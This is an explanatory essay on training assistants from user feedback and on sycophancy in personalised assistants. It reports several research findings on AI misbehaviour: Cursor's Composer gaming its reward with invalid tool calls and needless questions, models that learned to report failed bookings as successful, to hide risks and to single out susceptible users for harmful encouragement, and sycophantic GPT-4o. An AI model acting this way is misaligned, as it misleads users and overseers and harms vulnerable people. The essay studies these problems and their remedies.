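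Kleine Buening and colleagues propose, but didn't test, adding principles to the hindsight prompt to guide how the teacher interprets each follow-up. If one principle forbade helping people cause harm, the teacher might still give a refusal a high probability after the user complained about it. *PolicyAlign* (2026) uses a similar technique for safety training, with a written safety policy in the teacher's prompt, but a user who keeps pushing against the policy would be a harder test. Kleine Buening and colleagues also call for transparency, consent and governance in the use of people's conversations.

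Hwang and colleagues recommend letting users see and correct the profile a system has inferred, and keeping guesses in it uncertain when there is little evidence. They also say a system shouldn't treat a user's approval as evidence that an answer is true. A company could also test each updated model on requests it should refuse, and restore the previous weights if the model starts to comply.

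## Training the shared model on ratings, reactions and acceptances

Self-distillation uses the wording of a follow-up message, which often includes what to change. A heart or a thumbs-up shows only that someone liked a response, but a product with millions of users collects enough of them to train on. Companies pool these reactions to train one model that serves everybody, so other people's reactions will influence Maya's answers even if she never presses a button.

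### Meta's experiment with heart reactions

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* describes how Meta trained versions of its assistant to earn more Love reactions, the hearts that users can attach to a message. The researchers first compared possible signals by how well each one, measured on a new user's first day, predicted whether that user would still be active 8 to 14 days later. They adjusted for how much the person had used the assistant on the first day. When the share of messages with hearts was ten percentage points higher, the odds of still being active were 8% higher. The same difference in thumbs-up was associated with 5% higher odds, and in thumbs-down with 7% lower odds.

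This is a weak reason to train on hearts. People who enjoy the assistant probably give more hearts and also come back more, so the hearts may not be what makes them return. Hearts are also rare, appearing on about 0.1% of messages, and Meta's most successful version raised that to only 0.128%. Even if hearts did make people stay, the regression implies that this rise would increase the odds of staying by only about 0.02%.

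The researchers then trained a reward model to predict whether a response would get a heart. On ordinary data, a model that always predicted "no heart" would be right 99.9% of the time, so they built a training set of a million examples in which 10% had hearts. Collecting those 100,000 hearts at the usual rate would take about 100 million messages.

Because hearts are so common in this training set, the reward model's raw scores are too high. The odds of an event with probability p are p/(1 − p). The odds of a heart are 0.1/0.9 in the training set and 0.001/0.999 in use, so they are 111 times higher in training. The natural logarithm of 111 is 4.7, which gives the correction:

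log-odds in use = log-odds from the reward model − 4.7

A raw score of 0.10 has log-odds of −2.2. Subtracting 4.7 gives −6.9, a probability of about 0.001, so a response with that score is as likely to get a heart as the average message. A response that scores 0.50 has a chance of just under 1%.

The correction doesn't change which response scores highest, and Meta's training depended mainly on that. The model wrote four responses to each prompt, and training moved it towards the best of them. The correction would matter if a developer added the raw score to another reward, because the gap between raw scores of 0.10 and 0.50 is about 50 times the real gap between 0.1% and 0.9%.

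Like other ratings, hearts don't compare two responses to the same message. To test how much this matters, the researchers took a public set of paired comparisons, kept one response from each pair and labelled it good or bad. A reward model trained on these single labels was only about 3% less accurate at ranking pairs than one trained on the original comparisons. However, annotators had judged every response in that dataset, whereas very few users give hearts.

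As a further check, the researchers scored ten earlier versions of the assistant on 10,000 fixed prompts. The average scores correlated at 0.95 with the changes in the rate of heart reactions that Meta had seen in live tests. Meta could therefore use the score to identify a release that would earn fewer hearts. But nobody had trained those versions to raise the score. Training a model to do so can produce responses that score too highly, and the correlation may no longer hold.

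Finally, the researchers trained a Llama model with 70 billion parameters on three rewards. Two of them, helpfulness (weighted 0.7) and safety (weighted 0.3), came from annotators' judgements. The third was the predicted chance of a heart reaction, which had a weight of 0 in the baseline, 0.1 in a moderate version and 0.3 in an aggressive one. Each version answered at least a million prompts from real users.

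| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in live heart rate | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations in tests | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Needless refusals in tests | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Responses containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

For every million responses, the aggressive version received about 280 more hearts than the baseline, and about 21,000 more of its responses contained "bye". People often give a heart to close a conversation, so in the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to have a heart. The model learned this pattern and overused phrases such as "bye, sending love!" In one conversation, the user typed gibberish several times and the model said goodbye each time. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions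 as the baseline.

Otherwise, the main change was a more cheerful tone. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. This training would do little to improve the answers to Maya's questions about drugs, because the reward model for hearts was poor at distinguishing true answers from false ones. It also tended to give justified refusals lower scores. The researchers tried to filter such cases out of the training data, but this barely helped, so they relied on the safety reward to compensate.

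The paper's summary is too generous to the aggressive version in describing hearts as rising by up to 28% "while maintaining helpfulness and safety". That version scored 0.25 below the baseline on helpfulness. Because the scores come from a Bradley-Terry model, this gap corresponds to a probability of about 56% that the baseline's response would be judged more helpful. For the moderate version, the probability is about 52%.

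The heart scores probably overestimated the gains as well. They rose by 18% for the moderate version and 33% for the aggressive one, while the live increases were 9.7% and 28%. Both differences are within the margin of error, but over-optimising a score would produce differences in the same direction.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had a more public failure with user feedback. On 24 April 2025, it began releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which 500 million people were using each week. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback, and it gave a fuller account three days later in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

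The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial separately, including fresher data and new ways of using feedback and memory. One change added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the ratings reward probably made the problem worse because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. Memory also increased sycophancy in some cases (see the next section). OpenAI's assessment was an early one, and neither account gives the weight of the ratings reward or the result of training without it.

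A small change in weights can have a large effect on a model. Suppose Maya asks whether she can learn the whole kidney syllabus on the night before her exam. The main reward favours an honest answer over an encouraging one by 1 point, while the thumbs reward favours the encouraging answer by 3 points. If the thumbs have weight w and the main reward has weight 1 − w, the honest answer leads by

(1 − w) × 1 − w × 3 = 1 − 4w

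The lead is 0.2 when w is 0.2, and −0.2 when w is 0.3. If the starting model gives the two answers equally often and β, the coefficient of the penalty in RLHF, is 0.1, the optimal policy gives the honest answer 88% of the time when w is 0.2 and 12% of the time when w is 0.3.

Before the release, OpenAI ran offline tests, which score a model on fixed sets of prompts. The results generally looked good, but none of the tests OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy. OpenAI also ran A/B tests, giving the new version to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. These tests count thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other things, so OpenAI was partly judging the model by the same signal it had used to train it.

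Expert testers on the staff had also tried the model, and some said it felt slightly off. Their concerns were mainly about its tone and style, and they didn't flag sycophancy. OpenAI had to weigh their unease against the good results from the other tests. It released the update because users had responded well, and later called this "the wrong call".

The release reached everyone on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that there was a problem with the model's behaviour. Late that night, the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before every conversation, to reduce the harm. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

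OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's personality, reliability or honesty as reasons to block a release, even when A/B tests look good. It said it would test for sycophancy before each release, give more weight to hands-on testing and sometimes offer volunteers an early trial. It also promised to announce small updates and explain their known limitations. In its first account, OpenAI had promised to give long-term satisfaction much more weight and to let users choose among several default personalities.

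### What companies have done since

In August 2025, OpenAI said it had changed how it uses feedback and was improving its measures of long-term usefulness. Its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the company scored responses for sycophancy and used the score as a reward in training. On test prompts, the sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o to 0.052 for the main GPT-5 model and 0.040 for the version that reasons before it answers. In early A/B tests of the main model, sycophantic responses became 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying users.

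These are large improvements, but the live figures come from samples of individual responses, so they don't show how an assistant affects someone over months. OpenAI also continued to learn from users' behaviour. It trained GPT-5's router, which chose the model for each request, partly on when users switched models and which responses they preferred. None of these accounts gives the weight that thumbs ratings still have in training.

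Meta has become more cautious about training directly on reactions. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, describe 15 versions of a model that plays AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. They trained smaller models to predict signals such as a thumbs-up, a heart, or another message from the user within ten minutes. They then decided against using these predictions as direct rewards in reinforcement learning, because they had found four biases:

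- Users seldom give a thumbs-up to a clarifying question but often give one to the final answer, so the predictions favour long answers over questions.
- Users tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where thanks and good wishes are common, so the predictions favour flattery.
- The ratio of positive to negative ratings varies by activity, for example between romantic role-play and image generation. A model can therefore predict ratings by recognising the activity instead of judging the response.
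- The predictions depend too much on how satisfied the user seemed earlier in the conversation and too little on the latest response.

Nie and colleagues instead used the predictions for thumbs-up and for continuing the conversation as extra scores to rank candidate responses, then trained on the best ones. Ranking responses to the same conversation should remove much of the bias from the activity and the user's earlier mood, because these affect every candidate's score similarly. But it doesn't remove the bias towards friendly endings. Meta's experiment with hearts also picked the best of several responses to the same prompt, and the model still learned to say goodbye too often.

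Rewarding the model when users continue the conversation penalises answers that leave a user with nothing more to ask.

### Code suggestions that users accept or reject

Whether a user accepts a suggestion can be more closely tied to the task than a heart reaction. In the code editor Cursor, a feature called Tab predicts a programmer's next edit, and the programmer either presses the Tab key to accept it or carries on typing. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, September 2025) explains how the company trains the model on these choices. Tab handles more than 400 million requests a day, so the company gets far more evidence from it than it would from a button that people rarely press.

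In their simplified example, the model earns 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If p is the probability that the user will accept a suggestion, the expected reward for showing it is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore does best by showing a suggestion only when p is above 25%. Cursor's actual reward also accounts for the suggestion's size and possible later edits elsewhere in the code.

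The training method needs data from the current version of the model, so Cursor has to release each new version to users before it can calculate the next update. This took 1.5 to 2 hours per step. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. Since 0.79 × 1.28 is 1.01, users accepted about as many suggestions as before but saw fewer unwanted ones. If the old acceptance rate was 30%, for example, the number of rejected suggestions fell by about 30%.

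Even acceptance data involves some guesswork. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open-source system, modelled on Cursor's, that records a rejection if the user makes another edit or doesn't press Tab within ten seconds. A programmer who spends 11 seconds reading a long suggestion before accepting it would count as having rejected it.

Cursor later used a similar method for Composer, an agent that edits files and runs commands. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) reported that the company could train and release a new version as often as every five hours. In A/B tests, the agent's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%.

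Composer also learned two ways to game its reward. One used invalid tool calls, such as a badly formed command to read a file. Cursor at first discarded any example containing an invalid call, so Composer learned to make them on tasks where it would probably fail, which avoided a negative reward. Cursor fixed this by counting these calls as failures.

The other problem, which was harder to spot, was that Composer learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. It did this because part of the reward depended on the quality of its edits, and it received no penalty for code it didn't write. The share of responses with edits fell sharply. Cursor noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward.

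The formula for Tab helps to explain what happened. If an edit earned p − 0.25 and a question earned 0, an agent would earn the most by asking a question whenever p was below 25%, even if it had already asked five. A programmer loses very little when no suggestion appears, but answering a question takes time, and a reward that ignores this time will encourage too many questions. Meta's thumbs ratings also failed to measure whether a question was worth asking, but they discouraged questions, because users seldom rewarded them.

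Jackson and colleagues argue that it is harder for a model to get away with gaming its reward in live use than in simulation, because real users are trying to get work done and will object. This argument is more convincing for code, which a programmer can run and see fail, than for answers whose mistakes a user may not notice.

### Raising the score by changing the user

An assistant can also raise its score by changing what its users want. Suppose Maya is vegetarian and the assistant's reward is her rating of the recipes it suggests. Encouraging her to eat fish might raise her ratings, because there would be more recipes she could enjoy. She would sincerely like the new recipes, and her ratings wouldn't show that the assistant had changed her preferences.

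Carroll, Foote and colleagues study this problem mathematically in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024). The usual approach scores all of an assistant's actions with one fixed reward function. In their model, the reward also depends on the person's current state of mind, which the assistant's actions can change.

In one of their examples, Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories, but if the assistant shows them to him, he will start to believe them and want more. The first one earns −100 because Bob still dislikes it. Each later one earns 100. If doing nothing earns 0, the total reward for showing Bob conspiracy theories at each of H steps is

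−100 + 100 × (H − 1)

This is −100 for one step, 0 for two steps and 100 for three, so an assistant that maximises Bob's satisfaction at each moment will turn him into a conspiracy theorist if it plans at least three steps ahead. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for people with two possible states of mind and an irreversible change from one to the other. If the long-run average reward is higher after the change than it could be without it, an assistant that plans far enough ahead will cause the change.

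An assistant that considered only the next step would leave Bob alone but make other mistakes. In another example, clickbait satisfies a user now but makes them lose trust in later recommendations. A one-step assistant always chooses clickbait, while one that looks further ahead avoids it. A shorter planning horizon therefore prevents some kinds of harmful influence and encourages others.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible goals for an assistant and find a flaw in each:

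| What the assistant tries to satisfy | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The person's preferences at each moment | It pays to turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist |
| Their preferences at the end | Bob's earlier objections don't count at all, so influence pays even with one step |
| Their preferences at the start | If Bob starts as a conspiracy theorist, the assistant keeps him one |
| The preferences they would have had without the assistant | The assistant gives up on helping them to develop better ones |
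| Their preferences at each moment, with no influence allowed | There may be almost nothing the assistant can do |
| Their preferences at the next step only | Clickbait |
| One set of preferences that someone has judged correct | Somebody has to make that judgement |
| Every version of the person, each of which must do at least as well as without the assistant | In Bob's case, the assistant can only do nothing |

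Maya's change of diet shows why choosing between these goals is hard. If the assistant follows her original preferences, it will keep suggesting lentils after she has freely decided to eat fish. If it follows her final preferences, it may have an incentive to push her into the change. A person would probably want to know why she changed. Advice from her doctor is a good reason to respect the new preference, and months of persuasion by an assistant trained to get higher ratings is not, but her ratings could be identical in both cases.

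The question can't be settled mathematically either because, as Carroll and colleagues point out, a different story with the same structure can make the influence seem welcome. Bob's numbers could also describe someone who hates exercise until a coach gets them started. Carroll and colleagues suspect there is no definitive answer to what an assistant should maximise when preferences change, but they are cautiously optimistic because people manage to help one another in acceptable ways without having solved this problem.

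### Models that single out susceptible users

Bob and his rewards are invented, so the example doesn't show whether ordinary training would produce such strategies. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, mainly using a language model with 8 billion parameters. Simulated users rated the model's responses, and training made responses like the highly rated ones more likely and responses like the badly rated ones less likely. The researchers then repeated the process with the updated model.

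The conversations covered four situations in which a harmful response could earn a good rating:

- a user wants support for something harmful, such as taking drugs
- a user asks for a booking, but the booking tool fails and the user can't see the error
- a user is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking
- a user wants agreement with a political opinion

The model had already been through safety training and at first behaved well in most of these situations. Within a few rounds of training, it began to encourage drug use, agree with extreme opinions and report failed bookings as successful. It also learned to leave out the risks when users were unsure, which made them more likely to go ahead. Simulated users who went ahead had a good experience and then rated the conversation more highly, so the model gained reward by changing what users did. Williams and colleagues acknowledge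 that this part of the set-up was unrealistic.

In another version of the first situation, only 2% of users would reward harmful encouragement. The model was given a short description of each user, which presented the 2% as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot and everyone else as independent. It learned to encourage harmful behaviour in the 2% while giving the others appropriate advice. The same pattern appeared in a further test where the descriptions didn't say that anyone was gullible.

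The small size of the group gives little protection, as the average reward shows:

average reward = 0.98 × reward from most users + 0.02 × reward from susceptible users

If the model can tell the two groups apart, it can raise the second part without lowering the first. The same ability would let a shared model give short answers to Maya and long ones to someone else. The harm is also hard to see in an average. If approval among susceptible users rises from 50% to 90%, overall approval rises by 0.8 percentage points, which would look like a slight improvement in an A/B test.

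Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity weren't much help, because they often gave the trained models about the same scores as the original model. When only 2% of users were susceptible, the differences disappeared. These tests don't include the clues that the trained models had learned to respond to.

The experiment by Williams and colleagues shows that a model can learn through training to find and exploit users who reward harmful responses, if such users exist and the model can recognise them. It can't show how common these users are, because the researchers designed the simulated users to reward harmful responses. Even 2% of the 500 million people who used ChatGPT each week in April 2025 would be 10 million people. An assistant with a detailed profile of each user would also have plenty of clues about which ones reward such responses.

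### Longer measures, capped weights and vetoes

OpenAI's promise to give more weight to long-term satisfaction should help with responses that users come to regret, as in the clickbait example. But it could make Bob's problem worse, because a longer horizon gives the assistant more time to benefit from changing him. Long-term outcomes are also harder to train on. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* warns that retention is much harder to predict from individual responses than hearts are. Even a reliable measure of retention would count people who come back because they have grown dependent on the assistant.

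Giving user signals a low weight reduces both the benefit and the damage. In Meta's experiment, the moderate version's increase in hearts was about a third of the aggressive version's, and its loss in helpfulness was a little over a quarter as large. Its responses still contained "bye" almost three times as often as the baseline's.

A company can also set a limit on a model's gain in reward-model score and treat anything larger as suspicious. Nie and colleagues adopted such a limit after version 12 of their model failed. Its win rate against its predecessor was 70.7% when scored by a reward model trained on conversations with the public, but only 43.7% when scored by one trained on internal conversations. In the live test, a measure of how much active users engaged with the characters fell by 2.9%. Nie and colleagues recommend keeping the win rate below 65% and ideally near 60%. The next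 three versions stayed within the limit, and engagement rose again.

The cap is based largely on one failure, which Nie and colleagues recognised because engagement fell. If a model had learned to make lonely users dependent on it, engagement would probably have risen, and the company might have counted that version as a success.

Correcting a reward model doesn't always remove an unwanted behaviour. When Nie and colleagues hid all emojis from the reward model, the average number of emojis per response still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. The model being trained was imitating the emojis in earlier messages, so the researchers had to clean up the training conversations as well.

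Another remedy is to count hearts as a reward only if the response is already helpful enough. Training could then reward the model for saying goodbye only when the user was actually leaving. Meta's researchers suggested this to reduce the excessive goodbyes but left it to future work.

*Aligning Large Language Models with Searcher Preferences* (2026) provides some related evidence from RedNote, a social platform with an AI search feature. The researchers compared a gated combination of rewards with a linear one during training, then tested their trained model on live traffic. The model improved all the core engagement measures, but the live test compared it with the existing production model, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the gate.

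A veto depends on how well the judge recognises harm. Williams and colleagues used another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often reduced the harm, but no version they tried worked best in every setting. In the booking test, the trained model stopped claiming that failed bookings had succeeded and learned to talk users out of booking instead, which is harder to detect. Adding general safety examples, up to 75% of the training data, had little effect on harmful encouragement. It did improve the model's results on standard tests, so a developer who relied on those tests might think the problem was solved.

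Penalising the fault directly is the remedy with the best evidence from a deployed product. OpenAI did this when it trained GPT-5 to be less sycophantic. The method works when a judge can recognise the fault in a single response. Meta could penalise unnecessary goodbyes in the same way, now that it knows about them. But a penalty can't cover a fault that nobody has thought of, or one that develops over months of conversations.

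To find such faults, companies need evidence that they haven't used as a reward. Expert testers noticed something odd about GPT-4o while its thumbs ratings looked good, and a fall in the number of edits showed that Composer was asking too many questions. These checks become less reliable if a company keeps choosing models that pass them. For example, if OpenAI rejected every version that its testers disliked, it would gradually select for models that please its testers.

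## Why personalised assistants agree too much

Maya believes that spirulina, an edible alga sold as a supplement, gives vegetarians all the vitamin B12 they need. She is wrong, because most of the B12 in spirulina is in a form the human body can't use. She has mentioned the belief in several chats, so her profile now contains it, along with her job and diet. If she asks whether spirulina is a good source of B12, the assistant should tell her it isn't, but the profile may bias it towards the answer she expects.

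*PersistBench* (2026) uses the term memory-induced sycophancy for when a stored belief sways an answer that should be neutral and factual. According to *MemSyco-Bench* (2026), this can happen even if the user's request doesn't mention the belief. An assistant with a memory may also confirm things the user never told it. Hu and colleagues test for this in OP-Bench using plausible but false memories. OpenAI also found, when it investigated its GPT-4o update, that memory had increased sycophancy in some cases.

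### When agreement is warranted

An assistant that disputed everything Maya said would be no more use to her than one that always agreed. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, therefore count agreement as sycophancy only when the situation calls for correction, qualification or resistance. In their study, carried out at Meta, the right response depends on the kind of claim:

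| What Maya might say | Kind of claim | Suitable response |
|---|---|---|
| "A well-planned vegetarian diet can be healthy" | Valid | Agree |
| "Spirulina gives me all the B12 I need" | Invalid | Correct it |
| "Vegetarians live longer" | Contested | Describe the evidence on both sides |
| "It's wrong to kill animals for food" | Value-based | Engage respectfully without endorsing or disputing it |
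| "I've had more energy since I gave up meat" | Unverifiable | Acknowledge the experience without confirming the cause |

Two further labels cover claims that are partly valid and claims that lack evidence.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues use this distinction to look for unwarranted agreement in three places: the human preferences that models learn from, the rubrics that automated judges apply during training, and the profile in the prompt.

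### Probes and grader

The second and third stages use SycoDrift, a purpose-built set of 3,298 messages called probes. Claude 4.5 Opus wrote these for 953 invented people, each with a one-paragraph profile. Every probe contains a doubtful claim and pressures the assistant to accept it, for example through flattery, hostility or a deadline. In one, a school student has built a college application essay around an unsupported statistic about student housing and mental health, and the application is due in three days. The probes are balanced across five subjects, seven kinds of pressure, two levels of stakes and three levels of openness to disagreement.

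A language model grades each response, taking into account how valid the claim is. It scores the response on a seven-point scale from 0 (strong challenge) to 6 (explicit validation), then marks whether the assistant agreed inappropriately. A response can fail even if it never says the user is right. For example, if Maya asked for a supplement plan based on spirulina and the assistant simply wrote one, the grader could fail that response.

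Three of the researchers labelled 299 responses by hand, discussed the cases they disagreed on, and finalised their labels. The grader matched the majority label on 275 responses (92%), and it matched expert labels on 92 of 99 further examples. In all 24 mismatches with the majority, the grader flagged inappropriate agreement where the majority saw none, so the rates of inappropriate agreement it reports are probably too high. Comparisons between conditions are more reliable, but they could still be wrong if a profile produces more of the borderline answers that the grader tends to flag.

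### A weak preference for agreement

If human feedback teaches models to flatter, people should tend to choose the more agreeable of two responses, especially when the user is wrong. Bhattacharjee and colleagues graded about 42,000 examples from three datasets. For each dataset, they calculated how often the preferred response was more agreeable than the alternative, minus how often it was less agreeable:

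| Dataset | Who chose | More agreeable | Equal | Less agreeable | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Paid crowdworkers | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | 10.6 points |
| Chatbot Arena | People comparing answers to their own requests | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | 8.6 points |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | 1.5 points |

The researchers conclude that the preference for agreement is weak and often concentrated where agreement is appropriate. Chatbot Arena is an important exception. The gap there was 14.2 points for valid factual claims but 23.4 points for invalid claims about morality or relationships. For the same kind of invalid claim, the gap was 3.4 points in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment. Chatbot Arena users were judging answers to their own requests, as Maya does when she rates an answer.

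A weak preference can also have a strong effect after training. When exactly one of two responses in HH-RLHF agreed inappropriately, people chose that response 58% of the time. As the earlier example about length showed, training can greatly amplify a majority of about that size. Real responses differ in many other ways, so the effect of agreement could be much smaller. Bhattacharjee and colleagues didn't train a model on these preferences, so they couldn't measure the effect.

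### Rubrics that reward agreement

Developers also train models on scores from LLM judges, which follow written rubrics. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a language model write rubrics for values such as supportiveness and empathy, without mentioning sycophancy. Some rubrics treated these values as a form of agreement. The supportiveness rubric penalised responses that "challenge the user's position", and the social harmony rubric favoured avoiding corrections even when the user was factually wrong.

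For each of 20 values, the researchers trained one copy of a small Llama model with a rubric that emphasised the value and another with a rubric that favoured its opposite. After 1,000 training steps, the first group agreed inappropriately with 39.88% of probes and the second with 36.93%. This gap of 2.95 points was still growing, up from 1.66 points halfway through training. A neutral rubric gave 37.89%, so emphasising the values raised the rate by about two points and favouring their opposites lowered it by about one.

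This shows that a well-meant rubric can make a model more sycophantic, but not how often that happens. The researchers picked these values from about 3,600 because they expected them to increase sycophancy. With 20 values chosen at random, the gaps went in both directions.

### The effect of the profile

The largest increase came from personalisation. When the researchers placed a user's profile directly before that user's probe, the average rate of inappropriate agreement across 14 models rose 6.97 points, from about 22% to 29%. The rate rose for every model, by between 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 points for GPT-4o Mini. For factual claims like Maya's, the average increase was 5.15 points.

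A profile of somebody else raised the rate by only 0.35 points, which could be chance, so the extra text alone doesn't explain the effect. Similarly, about 32,000 tokens of mathematics, science and coding questions lowered the rate by 1.45 points, while the same amount of the user's own past conversation raised it by 1.70. Another person's conversation raised it by about 2.2 points, so personal chat seems to make models more agreeable even when it comes from someone other than the user.

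The profile had less effect when a long conversation separated it from the probe. It added 3.87 points after the technical conversation and 1.82 after the user's own conversation, which may already have included much of the information in the profile.

These figures probably exaggerate what happens in ordinary use. Claude built each probe around something in the person's profile that would make disagreement awkward, such as expertise the person might apply to an unrelated subject. The matching profile then gave the tested model that same information. Maya's real profile would mostly contain recipes and shift times, which have little to do with most of her questions. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also expect real users' preferences to be sparser and less clear than those of invented people.

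Each model answered only one message, so the test can't show whether agreement increases over a conversation or whether the user eventually notices the mistake. The claims in the probes are also explicit, so the test doesn't cover the case where Maya asks a neutral question and only her profile reveals what she believes.

### When personal details make a model more critical

Personal information doesn't always increase agreement. *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (Kelley and Riedl, 2026) distinguishes a model's emotional support from its tendency to adopt a user's beliefs. Kelley and Riedl gave nine models questions with and without an invented description of the user's background and personality. An LLM judge compared the two answers, so a result of 50% would mean no difference.

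For personal advice, the judge found the personalised answer more emotionally validating 66% of the time, but more accepting of the user's view of the problem only 27% of the time. The models often used the description to suggest another way to see the problem. In debates, however, the personalised answer was more open to the user's position 70% of the time. On factual questions, personalisation did not systematically increase sycophancy.

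The descriptions contained traits rather than opinions about the topic, so the models had less to agree with than they would if told Maya's belief about spirulina. That may explain some of the difference from the Meta study.

Kelley and Riedl also simulated ten rounds of argument with the same model on both sides. The model defending a position became more likely to abandon it as the rounds went on. Adding a description of the challenger made no significant difference, but the defender conceded more often when the challenger argued from personal experience. A nurse who insists that spirulina has worked for her patients may therefore be harder to correct than one whose profile only lists her as a nurse.

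### Two weeks of real conversations

*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2026) used real people's chat histories. Over two weeks, 38 students at US colleges sent an average of 90 everyday requests each to a chatbot running GPT-4.1 Mini. The researchers then tested other models with these conversations, or with memory profiles a model had extracted from them.

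The study measured two kinds of sycophancy. One of them, agreement sycophancy, means being too approving of the user. The study tested for it with ten posts adapted from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. In all ten cases, the community had said yes. A response counted as sycophantic if it didn't hint that the user had done anything wrong.

| Model | Sycophantic responses with no history | Change with conversations | Change with a memory profile |
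|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | No significant change |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

The memory profiles had a surprisingly large effect, given that the Reddit dilemmas had nothing to do with the students' own lives. In the Meta study, a profile unrelated to the probe made almost no difference. One likely reason is that Jain and colleagues also instructed the models to personalise their responses, and they suspect that this instruction mattered more than the history itself. Unrelated synthetic conversations also increased agreement by 5 to 15 points in three of the models, whereas technical conversations reduced it slightly in the Meta study. The two studies used different models and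 tasks, so it's unclear which difference matters.

The results for Llama are less reliable because they exclude the many cases in which a long history made it produce nonsense. Neither kind of history affected GPT-5.1, but it approved of the user's behaviour in 41% of cases even with no history.

The second kind, perspective sycophancy, means reflecting the user's outlook too closely. An answer could correct Maya about spirulina and still discuss diet only from the viewpoint of a committed vegetarian. To test this, the students compared explanations of ten political topics written with and without their conversations as context, and rated on a four-point scale how closely each explanation matched their views.

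History alone did not significantly change these ratings for either model tested. But when a model had inferred a student's politics very accurately, its explanations were rated about a quarter to half a point higher for matching the student's views than when it had inferred nothing. Agreement sycophancy showed no such link to how accurately the model had inferred the student's personality. Removing political views from a profile might therefore reduce mirroring without making the model more likely to tell users they are wrong.

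### Why ratings won't fix it

Users don't reliably give sycophantic answers low ratings. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. Three experiments with 2,405 people then tested how such answers affected them.

In one experiment, 800 people each discussed a real conflict of their own with a version of GPT-4o. Half got a model instructed to treat their actions as justified, and half got one instructed to treat them as unjustified (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025, in an earlier version of the paper). After eight rounds of chat, people who had talked to the approving model rated themselves 1.04 points more in the right on a seven-point scale and were 0.49 points less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. Yet they rated its responses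 9% higher in quality and were 13% more inclined to use it again.

Nobody had established who was right in these conflicts, so some of the approval may have been warranted and some of the criticism unfair. The experiment also had no neutral model, and people may simply dislike one that always condemns them. The other two experiments partly avoid the first problem because they used conflicts in which Reddit users had judged the person to be in the wrong. Participants who imagined being that person still preferred the approving answers, and the effect on how right they felt was larger.

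People's judgements of the conflict did not differ significantly between warm and neutral advice, or between advice they were told came from a human and advice they were told came from an AI. Making an assistant sound less friendly is therefore unlikely to solve the problem.

If Maya gives a thumbs-up to an answer that praises spirulina, a system that learns from her ratings may become more likely to agree with her again.

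### Possible remedies

Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest leaving the profile out when a question calls for factual correction. They didn't test a system that decides when to do this, but their results indicate that removing the profile would bring the average rate of inappropriate agreement on their probes from 29% back to 22%, leaving about three-quarters of the inappropriate agreement in place.

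It could also remove facts that the answer needs. Maya's diet puts her at greater risk of B12 deficiency, so a good answer would account for it. A system could first judge the claim without her profile, then use the profile to write the advice without changing the verdict. Jain and colleagues propose a related check for sycophancy, which compares the personalised answer with one written without any history. They didn't test it as a remedy, and it would miss errors that appear in both answers.

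Another option is to store style separately from beliefs. "Short answers at work" could apply to many requests, while "believes that spirulina supplies enough B12" would be labelled as Maya's opinion and stay out of factual answers. None of these studies tested such a profile. The separation may also be incomplete, since Kelley and Riedl found that demographic details alone made one model more open to the user's side in a debate. Even a preference for warmth may affect accuracy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues cite work by Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher finding that training models to be warm could make them less accurate and more sycophantic.

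Maya could instead add a standing instruction such as "tell me plainly when I'm wrong". The evidence that this would help is indirect. Without a profile, the models in the Meta study agreed inappropriately with 34.2% of probes from users who seemed closed to disagreement and 14.0% of probes from users who invited disagreement. That difference is almost three times the average effect of a profile, but the two sets of probes also contained different claims, which may explain part of the difference.

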